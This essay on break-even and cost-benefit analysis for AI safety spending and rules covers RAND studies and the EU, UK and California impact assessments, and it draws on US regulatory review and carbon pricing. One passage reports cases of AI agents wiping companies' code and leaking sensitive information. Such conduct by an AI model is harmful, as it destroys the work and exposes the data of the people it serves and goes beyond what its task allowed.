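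They defend their estimate of the package's effect by imagining a very large number of worlds that differ in everything we are unsure about, with each possibility appearing as often as the evidence suggests it is likely. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, which they call a low bar. This thought experiment makes the claim easier to grasp, but it adds no evidence, because a sceptic who doubted the probability will doubt the number of worlds for the same reasons. The authors also say that a full defence would need more detail than they have space for, and that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would achieve.

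The Covid-19 calculation is a better reply because an official can examine it without having an opinion on human extinction. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year, and the measures need to remove only about a fifth of that risk.

There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and the authors call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three. The estimates rely partly on surveys of machine learning researchers, and the authors note that small changes to the wording of an earlier survey changed the answers implausibly. If Ord's 10% per century is right, the AI risk is about 1% per decade, and the $10 billion for AI breaks even if it removes 0.15% of that risk. If the risk this decade is only 1 in 10,000, the money has to remove about 15% of it to break even.

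### What would have to be true

The reductions needed for each part of the package come from break-even analysis, with effectiveness as the unknown instead of the price. RAND published a break-even study in March 2026. It examines whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI research could be worthwhile under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to a summary in *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), the Dutch version of a page on the public discussion site Society Speaks.

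Suppose the government spends $10 billion, the most that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI safety and governance. How effective the programme must be to justify its cost depends on the loss it might prevent.

| Loss if the event happens | Reduction in probability needed |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 in 10 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100 |
| $16 trillion, the estimated US cost of Covid-19 | 1 in 1,600 |
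| $100 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| $646 trillion, a global catastrophe at Shulman and Thornley's cautious price | 1 in 65,000 |

Over the worked example's range of $1 trillion to $100 trillion, the programme passes at every price if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 100, and fails at every price if the reduction is less than 1 in 10,000. For reductions in between, the result depends on the price used.

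An official may be able to avoid the question of catastrophe, because the programme would also pay for itself if it prevented ten accidents that each cost $1 billion. RAND's other study, from October 2025, covers prevention, mitigation and response. RAND says it explores "what must be true" for the benefits of each approach to justify its cost. Its authors appear to be Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, whose report that year mentions industrial accidents, "9/11s" and extinction events in its title. Jackson (2026) says in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that he and Frelinger based plausible AI scenarios on real cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The costs ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more, and even the largest of these incidents fell well short of a national or global catastrophe.

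Jackson expects such accidents to become common. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. AI agents that act quickly inside such systems could make this worse. Jackson cites cases in which agents wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information. Enough of these accidents could cancel out much of AI's economic benefit and, in his worse scenarios, make the net benefit negative.

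If AI added $500 billion a year to the economy and accidents cost 2% of that, the yearly loss would be $10 billion. A $10 billion programme that prevented a tenth of this loss would recover its cost in ten years, before discounting. These figures are invented, but officials could check the real ones against insurance claims and incident reports, which they cannot do for human extinction. As with Covid-19, officials can justify a measure that pays for itself by preventing ordinary accidents without agreeing on a price for catastrophe.

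Prevention and response require different assumptions. Let p be the probability of an accident and L the loss it would cause. A preventive measure that removes a share r of the probability is worth p × r × L. A response measure, such as a plan for restoring a failed payment system, leaves the probability unchanged but avoids a share s of the loss, so it is worth p × s × L. A government that adopts both gains

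p × L × (r + s − rs)

The last term appears because part of the response plan goes unused if prevention works. Suppose an accident has a 10% probability and would cost $50 billion. Prevention cuts the probability by a fifth, and the response plan cuts the damage by a fifth. Each is worth $1 billion alone, but together they are worth $1.8 billion. If each costs $0.9 billion, either one passes a cost-benefit test alone, but adding the second loses $0.1 billion.

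The size of the event can also change which measure is better. A plan for restoring services may avoid much of the loss from an accident but none of the loss if everyone dies. An analyst who used a single range for the price of "an AI disaster" would miss this difference, because they would be assuming that each measure avoids the same share of the loss in every event. Comparing prevention with response therefore requires a separate calculation for each kind of event.

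### The dispute over break-even analysis

Sunstein, who once headed the White House's regulatory review office, defends break-even analysis as useful when officials know a lower or an upper bound on the benefits. The programme should go ahead if the lower bound exceeds the break-even value, and should not if the upper bound is below it. Official US guidance also suggests the method for benefits that agencies cannot price. Critics ask what it adds when neither bound is known. In that case, the official learns nothing new, only that a $10 billion programme is worthwhile if its benefits exceed $10 billion.

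Of the two numbers that make up the benefit of AI spending, the price of a catastrophe has a fairly solid lower bound. If a global catastrophe would kill most Americans, and a statistical life is worth at least $7 million, the loss is hundreds of trillions of dollars even after discounting. Officials can use this lower bound to approve a programme, but without an agreed upper bound they cannot reject one because the price is too low.

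By contrast, the initial risk sets an upper bound on effectiveness, because a programme cannot remove more risk than there is. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, a $10 billion programme fails the cost-benefit test at Shulman and Thornley's cautious price however well it works. But the lower bound may be zero, because research can fail, and the critics' question is then hard to answer. Shulman and Thornley deal with it by asserting that their package would lower the risk by at least 1 in 1,000, and their conclusion is no more reliable than that assertion.

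Break-even analysis can still help when no bound is known, because it shows which disagreements affect the decision. Suppose one adviser thinks the programme would lower the probability of a global catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 and another thinks 1 in 10,000. Both should support it at the cautious price, because both estimates are above the break-even figure of 1 in 65,000. A third adviser who says 1 in a million should oppose it, and officials can concentrate on why her estimate is so much lower.

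A threshold such as 1 in 65,000 is open to misuse because it sounds easy to meet, and its small size is no evidence that a programme meets it. Officials can guard against this by also stating the threshold as a share of the initial risk, as with the 0.15% and 15% for the AI part of the package. An engineer can say more about whether a research programme would prevent one in seven of the failures she worries about than about whether it would reduce the risk by 15 in a million.

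### Rules that bind firms

Both the package and the RAND study of March 2026 concern public spending, where the government sets the cost in advance. If a $10 billion research programme fails, the country loses $10 billion and whatever else it could have bought. The cost of a rule that binds firms isn't capped in this way, because the largest part of it may come from delay.

Even a short delay can change the result. Rule A in the worked example costs $0.5 billion and breaks even if a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. If the rule also postpones AI benefits worth $500 billion a year by one week, it costs about $9.6 billion more and its break-even value rises to about $101 trillion. That is just above the top of the example's range, so the rule fails at every value in the range. For a rule, break-even analysis has to treat the cost as a range too, and firms have a reason to argue for the high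 end.

The effect of a rule also depends on how firms respond. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, say it remains uncertain how well legal and policy measures lower these risks. They ran a structured survey of 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to identify the most promising approaches. Such a survey can help officials decide which rules to examine first, but it cannot supply the firm lower bound on effectiveness that a break-even test needs, because the experts are judging measures with a short record.

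A rule may still achieve something that spending cannot, because it can require developers to use safety research. Shulman and Thornley warn that companies and countries in a race may neglect safety, and that the developers most likely to release a dangerous system are those that most underestimate the danger. Research grants do little about this, because such developers have no reason to use the results. Research and rules can also make each other more effective. If public research produced a safety test that took a day instead of a week, a rule requiring the test would cause less delay and would bring the research to firms that would otherwise have ignored it.

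## Official assessments of AI rules in the EU, the UK and California

In 2023 the British government estimated the costs of three possible AI rules to the nearest £100,000, but it rated the harm each would prevent only as low, medium or high. The EU's cost study also covered only what firms would pay to comply, and a critic of California's figures disputes only the costs. The rules in all three places apply to things like recruitment software, loan decisions and personal data rather than frontier AI, and most of the firms that would pay have never trained a large model. Still, officials had to choose between rules without an agreed price for the harm, as they would with a catastrophe.

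### The EU's five options

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a general law on AI for the EU. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) sets out five options besides the baseline.

| Option | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | A voluntary labelling scheme |
| 2 | Separate rules for particular sectors |
| 3 | Mandatory requirements for high-risk applications |
| 3+ | Option 3, plus codes of conduct for other applications |
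| 4 | Mandatory requirements for all AI applications, whatever their risk |

The Commission chose option 3+, according to Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study for the British government. The Commission compared the options on efficiency, coherence, proportionality and how well they would achieve four objectives: safe systems that respect people's rights, legal certainty, effective enforcement and a single market. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's own reviewers, gave the draft a positive second opinion in *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*.

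The EU's cost figures came from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) reports early estimates that compliance would cost between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion in 2025. Frontier Economics objects in its annexes, *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, that the EU study calculated only total compliance costs. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already asked for a review of the EU assessment because it neglected the effects on small firms and on investment.

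These objections concern costs that the study left out, but even a complete account of costs could not have settled the choice between options 3 and 4. Option 4 would extend the mandatory requirements to low-risk systems, so it is better only if preventing the extra harm is worth more than the extra cost. If the study had used a range for the value of preventing harm, option 3 might have been better at the low end and option 4 at the high end. The choice between options 3 and 3+ depends much less on that value. If the codes of conduct added by 3+ are voluntary and cost the government little, they are worthwhile at almost any value in the range, as long as they do some good.

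None of the five options includes rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that matters for frontier AI. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology points out that ChatGPT had not been released when the Commission proposed the Act. Legislators added the duties on these models later, so the 2021 estimates do not cover the cost of those duties or the risk they remove.

Even a crude cost estimate would have been enough for a break-even test. The early estimates for the whole Act could have served, though they are probably far too high for the duties on general-purpose models alone. At those costs, the duties would have to lower the probability of a €100 trillion catastrophe by between 1.6 and 3.3 in 100,000 to pay for one year of compliance. For a €1 trillion catastrophe, the required reduction would be between 1.6 and 3.3 in 1,000. The required reduction therefore varies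 by a factor of two across the compliance cost estimates and by a factor of 100 across the two catastrophe values.

### What the UK counted

The British assessment came out in March 2023 with a consultation on AI regulation. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology compared three options with doing nothing, over ten years and at a discount rate of 3.5%. Option 1 would give existing regulators a set of principles to follow voluntarily. Option 2 would add a legal duty to take the principles into account and a central team to support the regulators. Option 3 would create a new AI regulator and copy the requirements of the draft EU Act.

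| Option | Costs (£m) | Benefits in money (£m) | Net benefit (£m) | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Option 1 | 203.4 | 35.9 | −167.6 | Low |
| Option 2 | 387.0 | 35.9 | −351.1 | Medium |
| Option 3 | 7,566.7 | 56.7 | −7,510.1 | High |

The department preferred option 2, although doing nothing had the best monetary total and option 1 the second best. Officials based this choice on a list of each option's advantages and drawbacks for growth, public trust and Britain's position as a leader in AI, and judged that option 2 had the best balance.

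The only benefit the department valued in money was extra profit for AI firms. It assumed that options 1 and 2 would each raise public trust in AI by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It multiplied this by 40%, the share of perceived risk that regulation could affect, and by 0.12, a measure of how much perceived risk changes people's intention to buy. With revenue of £11.2 billion and a profit margin of 10%, the extra profit came to £2.7 million in 2023. Data sharing added £0.1 million. The total excludes losses to people harmed by AI, such as someone wrongly refused a loan, except through the profits firms would lose if people trusted AI less.

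The department also described two ways in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could work in any field requiring human-level intelligence, could create an existential risk. Someone might program it to do something devastating, or it might find a destructive way of achieving a useful goal. The department called it "prudent and sensible" to build the capacity to regulate such systems, but gave no probability or monetary cost for either scenario.

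Much of the evidence came from the Frontier Economics study. It compared a central AI regulator and changes to existing sectoral regulation with no further AI rules. The model covered bans, compliance costs, consumer trust, investment and the cost of regulators. The researchers assessed effects on trade and on harms such as discrimination and social manipulation only qualitatively, because they thought the benefit of preventing harm could not yet be quantified. They warned readers against drawing conclusions from the numbers alone.

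Even the monetary estimates depended on what officials decided to count. Frontier put the UK AI market at £16.7 billion in 2020, rising to £30 billion in 2025 and as much as £82.5 billion by 2040. The department's broader measure, which includes AI-related labour, rises from about £63 billion to £387 billion by 2040. Frontier also found that banning some systems would reduce the value of the AI market much more than any other measure would, whereas the department's total for option 3 includes £484 million for bans and £6.7 billion for compliance.

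The difference probably comes from counting profit instead of revenue. The department expected option 3 to ban the products of about 110 firms with average revenue of £3.4 million. That is about £374 million of lost revenue a year, but £37 million of lost profit. The department also added compliance costs for hundreds of thousands of firms that use AI but whose main business is not selling it.

### Whether a price for harm would have changed the choice

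The department could have used the net costs in the table to test its choice without putting a price on harm. Option 2 is better than doing nothing if it prevents more than £351 million of harm over the ten years. It is better than option 1 if it prevents at least £184 million more harm than option 1 does. Option 3 is better than option 2 only if it prevents a further £7.2 billion. The ratings of low, medium and high cannot show whether the differences are that large. They also cannot rule out any option, because every option with a higher rating also costs more.

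In its assessment, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology cited a 2018 estimate that workplace discrimination costs the UK £127 billion. Assuming AI caused 1% of this and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be about £127 million, which the department rounded to £100 million. Officials could not say what period the estimate covered because the 2018 report was no longer accessible online. If the benefit occurs only once, it covers less than a third of option 2's net cost. If it recurs every year for ten years, it is worth about £830 million after discounting, which exceeds the net cost without counting any other benefits.

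A range for the total harm from AI would have let officials see at what level of harm they would choose a different option. Suppose option 1 prevents 1% of that harm, option 2 3% and option 3 10%. These shares are invented, but they fit the ratings.

| Total harm from AI over ten years | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below about £12 billion | Do nothing |
| About £12 billion to £102 billion | Option 2 |
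| Above about £102 billion | Option 3 |

Option 1 is never the best on these assumptions. If officials could defend a range of £20 billion to £80 billion, option 2 would be best across that whole range. With a range of £5 billion to £500 billion, they could not choose between doing nothing, option 2 and option 3 without a further argument. The result also depends on the share of the harm that each option prevents. If option 3 prevented only 4%, it would be better than option 2 only when the total harm exceeded about £716 billion.

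Including catastrophe in the range might have made less difference than the size of the potential loss suggests. If a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion, option 3's extra £7.2 billion cost is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by a further 7 or so in 1,000. If a catastrophe would cost £100 trillion, the reduction needed is about 7 in 100,000. But option 3 copied requirements that the Commission had written for AI in areas such as toys, traffic management and exam scoring. If those requirements do nothing about AGI, the cost assigned to a catastrophe has no effect on the choice. The assessment did not include an option aimed at the most capable models, which an official worried about AGI would have needed.

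### How reliable the British cost figures are

The cost estimates rest on weak evidence. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology marked several important assumptions in red and noted that it had no evidence for them. These include the assumptions that firms would pay a tenth of the EU compliance cost under options 1 and 2, that a certain share of firms would take any action at all, and that businesses that use AI would face half the costs of businesses that sell it. These assumptions matter because businesses that use AI would bear about £513 million of option 3's £562 million compliance cost in 2023.

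The department therefore varied the share of AI-using businesses that would take action. The share ranged from 5% to 20% for option 2, with a central estimate of 10%, and from 20% to 60% for option 3, with a central estimate of 40%. Applying these shares to the department's example for 2023 gives the following compliance costs.

| Option | Low (£m) | Central (£m) | High (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 4 | 9 | 23 |
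| Option 2 | 9 | 17 | 30 |
| Option 3 | 295 | 562 | 818 |

The ranges for options 1 and 2 overlap, but option 2 costs more in every column. Option 1 could cost more only if many firms responded to the voluntary principles and few responded to the legal duty, which is hard to believe. The lowest estimate for option 3 is almost ten times the highest for option 2. Officials can therefore rank the options by cost despite having little evidence for the individual figures.

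The department treated the wide range for option 3 as a further reason to reject it, because the burden on business might be larger than expected. But the harm that option 3 would prevent was at least as uncertain, and someone cautious about harm could have treated that uncertainty as a reason to adopt the option.

### The dispute over California's costs

California's privacy agency has written rules on risk assessments and automated decisions. The risk assessment rules would require businesses to assess the danger to consumers' privacy when handling personal data in certain ways, such as selling it. The automated decision rules would require businesses to tell people when software makes significant decisions about them, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan, and to let them opt out. Economists working for the state estimated that the risk assessment rules would cost $207 million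 in the first year and the automated decision rules $835 million. A separate rule on cybersecurity would cost $2 billion.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that the official figures are too low. The state's economists assumed that a business would spend 120 hours on risk assessment in the first year, at $56.40 an hour, which comes to $6,768. Up to 52,326 businesses might have to comply. The economists averaged the totals for a quarter, half and all of these businesses, which amounts to assuming that about 58% would be affected. They expected costs in later years to be 15% to 30% of the first year's.

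Rinehart's ten-year totals are about ten times too high for the inputs he gives. Using the official figures, he reports that risk assessments would cost $4 billion to $7 billion. But $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each of the next nine years add up to at most $765 million before discounting. His other totals contain the same error. The next table shows all the totals recalculated with his inputs and 2% discount rate.

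| Assumptions | Risk assessments ($bn) | Automated decisions ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Official average | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| All covered businesses, official wages | 0.8 to 1.2 | 3.1 to 4.8 |
| All covered businesses, contractors' rates | up to 3.1 | up to 21 |
| All covered businesses, hours estimated by chatbots | 4.7 to 7.4 | up to 17.7 |

After the correction, the highest estimate for risk assessments is still about 16 times the lowest. Counting every business raises the total by a factor of 1.7, which explains part of the gap. Rinehart is right that an average of three scenarios hides the range. However, his preferred estimate includes every business, and it is better used as an upper bound because a business that does not sell personal data, process sensitive data or automate important decisions has little to assess.

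Differences in hourly rates explain another part of the gap. Rinehart suggests that small firms will have to hire contractors, at $148 an hour for risk assessments (the official rate is $56.40) and $395 for programming (officially $91.14). Some firms will, but those with their own lawyers and programmers won't need to, so the contractor rates are also better suited to an upper-bound estimate.

The largest increase for risk assessments comes from the number of hours. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the work. Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours for the first year and 150 to 240 hours for each later year, while the official figures were 120 hours for the first year and 18 to 36 for each later year. ChatGPT's estimate for the first year was 90 to 250 hours. Rinehart calls all these estimates "heroic". They are weak evidence, and much less useful than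 real compliance records would be, because they are not based on measurements at any business and may reflect how people usually write about regulation.

There is good reason to distrust official estimates of paperwork, but they are not always too low. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

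An uncertain cost widens the range in which officials cannot tell whether a rule is worthwhile. At the official wage, a first-year risk assessment pays for itself if it prevents $6,768 of harm per business. At the contractors' rate, it has to prevent $17,760. If the harm prevented is worth an amount between those two figures, the assessment is worthwhile only at the official wage. The hourly rate, like the price of a catastrophe, is the same for every version of the rule, but an error in the number of hours may affect only one version and so change how the versions rank.

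Rinehart does not estimate how much harm the rules would prevent, and he accepts that the costs might be justified. His figures therefore cannot show whether California should have chosen different rules.

He also discusses a proposed federal rule much closer to frontier AI regulation, which would have required companies with very advanced models or large computing clusters to report to the Department of Commerce every quarter. The department expected at most 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on this. Industry groups said it would take much more, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

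For a rule like this, even a large error in the paperwork cost may not matter. At about $100 an hour, the official estimate comes to $0.5 million a year, while 15 companies spending $815,500 each would spend $12.2 million. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the rule breaks even if it lowers the probability by 0.5 in a million on the first figure, or about 12 in a million on the second. Officials who thought reporting would lower the probability by 1 in 10,000 could support the rule without settling the dispute over hours. They would still need a reason to expect that reduction, because reporting can prevent a catastrophe only if someone acts on the reports.

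### Assessing rules when the harm may be near-existential

Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis does not suit AI rules well because the costs and benefits are very uncertain and the harm could be almost existential. They consider several other approaches, including break-even analysis, which would have given the British department the thresholds of £351 million, £184 million and £7.2 billion.

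They also see lessons in environmental regulation, where officials have worked towards a standard measure of risk. One model could be the British assessment form, which has a line for the change in carbon dioxide emissions, in tonnes, that a rule would cause. The form has no line for the risk of catastrophe. One possible unit for AI is a reduction of 1 in a million in the probability of a defined catastrophe. In this unit, the three rules in the worked example compare as follows.

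| Rule | Units of risk removed | Cost per unit ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5.0 |
| B | 300 | 6.7 |
| C | 250 | 12.0 |

Officials can again reject C without putting a monetary value on the catastrophe. They can also see that each unit B removes beyond the 100 that A removes costs $7.5 million.

A standard unit would also make it harder for two departments to use different definitions of success. But it would have to account for the size of an event, because preventing an accident that kills 100 people is worth less than preventing one that kills a billion. Officials also can't measure units of catastrophe the way engineers can often measure tonnes of carbon dioxide. If officials only guess that B removes 300 units, the table makes the guess look more solid than it is.

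Gibson and Tang think policymakers should err on the side of caution, in line with the precautionary principle. This is a sensible response to irreversible harm, and it favours acting before the evidence is complete, but it does not determine how much to spend. In the British case, a precautionary official might choose option 3 because it had the highest rating for reducing harm. If its requirements do not cover the most dangerous systems, that choice would cost £7.2 billion more without adding any protection from catastrophe. Caution is a reason to look for rules that reduce the worst risks, but officials still have to estimate which rules would do so.

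### A rule that officials can revise

Gibson and Tang also propose treating regulation as a real option. A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later. A real option applies this idea to practical decisions, such as building half a factory now and deciding next year whether to finish it. Similarly, a government that adopts an AI rule could delay, expand, revise or abandon parts of it as evidence arrives.

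Suppose a rule would cost $2 billion a year for two years, and is equally likely to lower the probability of catastrophe by 4 in 10,000 each year or to have no effect. Officials will find out which is true after a year. The table shows the rule's expected net benefit at three dollar values of a catastrophe.

| Policy | At $1 trillion ($bn) | At $10 trillion ($bn) | At $100 trillion ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
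| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the rule for two years regardless | −3.6 | 0 | 36 |
| Adopt it now and review after one year | −1.8 | 1 | 37 |
| Wait one year, then decide | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The version of the rule with a review is better than the fixed version by at least $1 billion, whatever dollar value officials place on a catastrophe. If the rule turns out to do nothing, they can drop it and save the second year's cost. They therefore do not need to agree on the value of a catastrophe to know that a review costing less than $1 billion is worth having.

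Waiting is better than adopting the rule now with a review if a catastrophe would cost less than $10 trillion, and adopting it now is better if the cost would be higher. The range of $1 trillion to $100 trillion includes both cases, so it does not determine which option is better. Real-option reasoning therefore supports including a review in the rule, but it does not establish when the rule should start.

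The British government's preferred option already had some of this flexibility. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology planned to start without a legal duty, monitor the results, legislate only if necessary and review the policy within three years. It expected a delay between the appearance of a new risk and a law against it, and judged this acceptable. That may be right for discrimination in hiring, since a later law can still help and courts can award compensation. It is much harder to defend for a catastrophe, which could happen during the delay. The department put no monetary value on the flexibility, so the net benefit of −£351 million leaves out an advantage that helped it choose option 2.

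Being able to repeal a rule later is worth less when firms pay most of the cost at the start. By the official figures, about 30% to 45% of the ten-year cost of California's risk assessments falls in the first year, and repealing the rule later would not recover that money. Under the UK's option 2, one-off costs are £8 million out of £387 million, so a government that dropped it early would avoid nearly all of the cost.

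The example also assumes that the evidence arrives on time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the case for delaying AI depends on how regulators learn about its harms. Learning mainly from seeing people use AI generally favours faster adoption, because harms then come to light sooner. A rule that slows adoption may therefore also delay the evidence needed to revise the rule. In the example, if the rule halved the chance that officials learn anything within the year, the review would be worth half as much at prices above $10 trillion.

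This argument is persuasive for harms that a country can observe and then correct, such as biased loan decisions. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Regulators would have to learn from safety tests, near misses and smaller accidents, and they could write those into the rule as grounds for review. For example, if they found that a required test fails to detect dangerous models, they would have a reason to replace it, whatever monetary value they assign to a catastrophe.

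## United States regulatory review and the example of carbon

A federal rule on frontier AI would raise the same problem that officials faced in the EU, Britain and California, because there is no agreed price for the harm. But American officials have a precedent in carbon. Since 2010, federal agencies have usually published a range for the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide, called the social cost of carbon. Some rules pass a cost-benefit test at every value in that range, and others pass at only some values. Officials have twice used the uncertainty as a reason to leave the damage out of the analysis altogether.

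### The route to a final rule

An agency needs authority from Congress before it can regulate frontier AI. It then drafts a rule with an analysis of its effects and sends both to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations. OIRA's staff ask for changes and pass on objections from other departments. The agency publishes the proposal, answers public comments and sends OIRA the final version. Companies can then challenge the rule in court, and Congress can cancel it.

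Graham and Noe (2026), two former OIRA officials, write in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* that President Biden doubled the $100 million threshold for a full benefit-cost analysis and President Trump reversed the change. Trump also extended OIRA's review to independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

Both benefits and costs count towards the threshold, so the dollar value assigned to a catastrophe can determine whether the agency needs a full analysis. The proposed reporting rule for AI developers would cost at most about $12 million a year, even on the industry's figures. But if it lowered the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, its benefit would be $100 million a year.

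Executive Order 14192, from January 2025, sets another test, which does not count benefits. It requires an agency that issues a new rule to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal and to offset the new costs. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) applies this from the 2025 fiscal year onwards. Rule B in the worked example would need $2 billion of savings elsewhere, whatever a catastrophe would cost. The order exempts national security rules, and an agency might argue that a frontier AI rule is one.

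OIRA reviews only what agencies send it, so nobody has to show that the benefits of doing nothing exceed its costs. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore, 2022) argues that this gap matters more for catastrophes than for car safety or air quality, because governments are more likely to worsen catastrophic risks by doing nothing than by acting rashly. The paper proposes that OIRA lead a regular search for measures against catastrophic risks that would pass a cost-benefit test. OIRA set a partial precedent under George W. Bush, when it sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to take up worthwhile rules they had neglected.

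### Two versions of the official guidance

Agencies follow Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB issued it in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). OMB withdrew the 2023 version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, which applies now.

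| Subject | 2003 version (in force) | 2023 version (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Probability distributions for rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more; scenarios if nobody can estimate the odds | Broadly similar |
| Attitude to risk | Expected values, as if society were indifferent to risk | No presumption of indifference |
| Effects without a price | A list that highlights the most important | A summary table in a prominent place |
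| Break-even analysis | Recommended if unpriced effects are likely to matter | Kept |
| Discount rate | 3% and 7% | 2%, falling for distant effects |
| Whose gains and losses | Mainly those of people in the United States | Those of people worldwide, in some cases |

Neither version gives a price for a catastrophe, but both allow an agency to state the range, describe what it cannot price and calculate a break-even value.

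The change in the treatment of risk matters more. The 2023 version included a formula for converting an uncertain loss into an equally bad certain one. It assumed that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more, with an elasticity of 1.4. If someone has a probability π of losing a share ℓ of her consumption, the share p that she would give up to remove the risk is

p = 1 − [(1 − π) + π(1 − ℓ)^(−0.4)]^(−2.5)

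In this example, a risk-averse person would give up 0.8% of her consumption to remove a 1% chance of losing half of it, compared with an expected loss of 0.5%. She would give up 3.7% to remove a 1% chance of losing 90%, where the expected loss is 0.9%. An agency that follows the 2003 default counts only the expected loss, so it would count about a quarter of what removing the second risk is worth to her.

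Discounting can matter even more. The next table shows Rule B's break-even value, in trillions of dollars, if the government pays the $2 billion now and the catastrophe would happen later.

| Years until the catastrophe | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 13.1 |
| 50 | 17.9 | 29.2 | 196 |

With a discount rate of 7% and a delay of fifty years, B fails at every price from $1 trillion to $100 trillion. At 2%, whether it passes still depends on the price. B is better than C in every cell because it costs less and achieves more, so officials could disagree about the discount rate and still reject C. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger within a decade or two, which makes the rate less important than for climate change.

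Agencies that follow the 2003 version may add a lower or declining discount rate to the two standard ones, as Graham and Noe point out. The 2023 version included a schedule that fell from 2% for effects before 2080 to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s, according to the National Law Review. But most of the experts who reviewed the draft wanted more than one rate. Blomquist (2024), in *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4*, quotes law professor Cary Coglianese's warning that a single rate would convey "a false sense of precision". The older guidance handles this uncertainty better because it uses more than one rate.

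A spending programme may face different guidance from a rule. In 2023 OMB updated Circular A-94, which covers federal spending, in a similar way to A-4, and Robinson noted in 2025 that OMB had not withdrawn the A-94 update. The government could therefore assign different values to a research grant and a safety rule that prevented the same catastrophe.

### From zero to a range

In 2006 the federal road safety agency set fuel economy standards for light trucks. It gave no monetary value to the carbon dioxide emissions that the standards would prevent, because published estimates varied too widely. Environmental groups and several states sued. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily. The judges wrote that the evidence supported a range of values,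 but that the value was "certainly not zero".

The court required the agency to explain why it had put a monetary value on other uncertain effects but not on carbon emissions. It did not decide which value was correct. An agency that counts the cost of an AI rule but leaves out the risk of catastrophe would face the same objection, at least if it has evidence that the rule lowers that risk.

After the ruling, agencies began using different figures. The Obama administration set up a working group in 2009 to agree on common estimates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*. The table shows the main published figures, in dollars per metric ton. Each column except the last gives averages at one discount rate.

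| Estimate | Lowest average | Central | Highest average | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, for emissions in 2010 | 5 (at 5%) | 21 (at 3%) | 35 (at 2.5%) | 65 (at 3%) |
| 2021, for emissions in 2020 | 14 (at 5%) | 51 (at 3%) | 76 (at 2.5%) | 152 (at 3%) |
| EPA 2023, for emissions in 2020 | 120 (at 2.5%) | 190 (at 2%) | 340 (at 1.5%) | none |

The 2010 figures are in 2007 dollars and the others in 2020 dollars. Most of the spread within each row comes from the discount rate, because much of the damage happens decades after the emission. The fourth column adds uncertainty about how much the climate warms and how much harm the warming does. EPA's 2023 figures are higher because it used lower discount rates and newer models of climate and damage, after the National Academies had recommended a different modelling framework in 2017.

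A range also depends on whose losses are counted. Trump's first administration used figures of roughly $1 to $7 a ton because it counted only damage within the United States and discounted at 3% and 7%. Counting only domestic harm could also matter a great deal for AI. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if a pandemic killed people everywhere at the same rate, counting only American deaths would leave out about 96% of the total.

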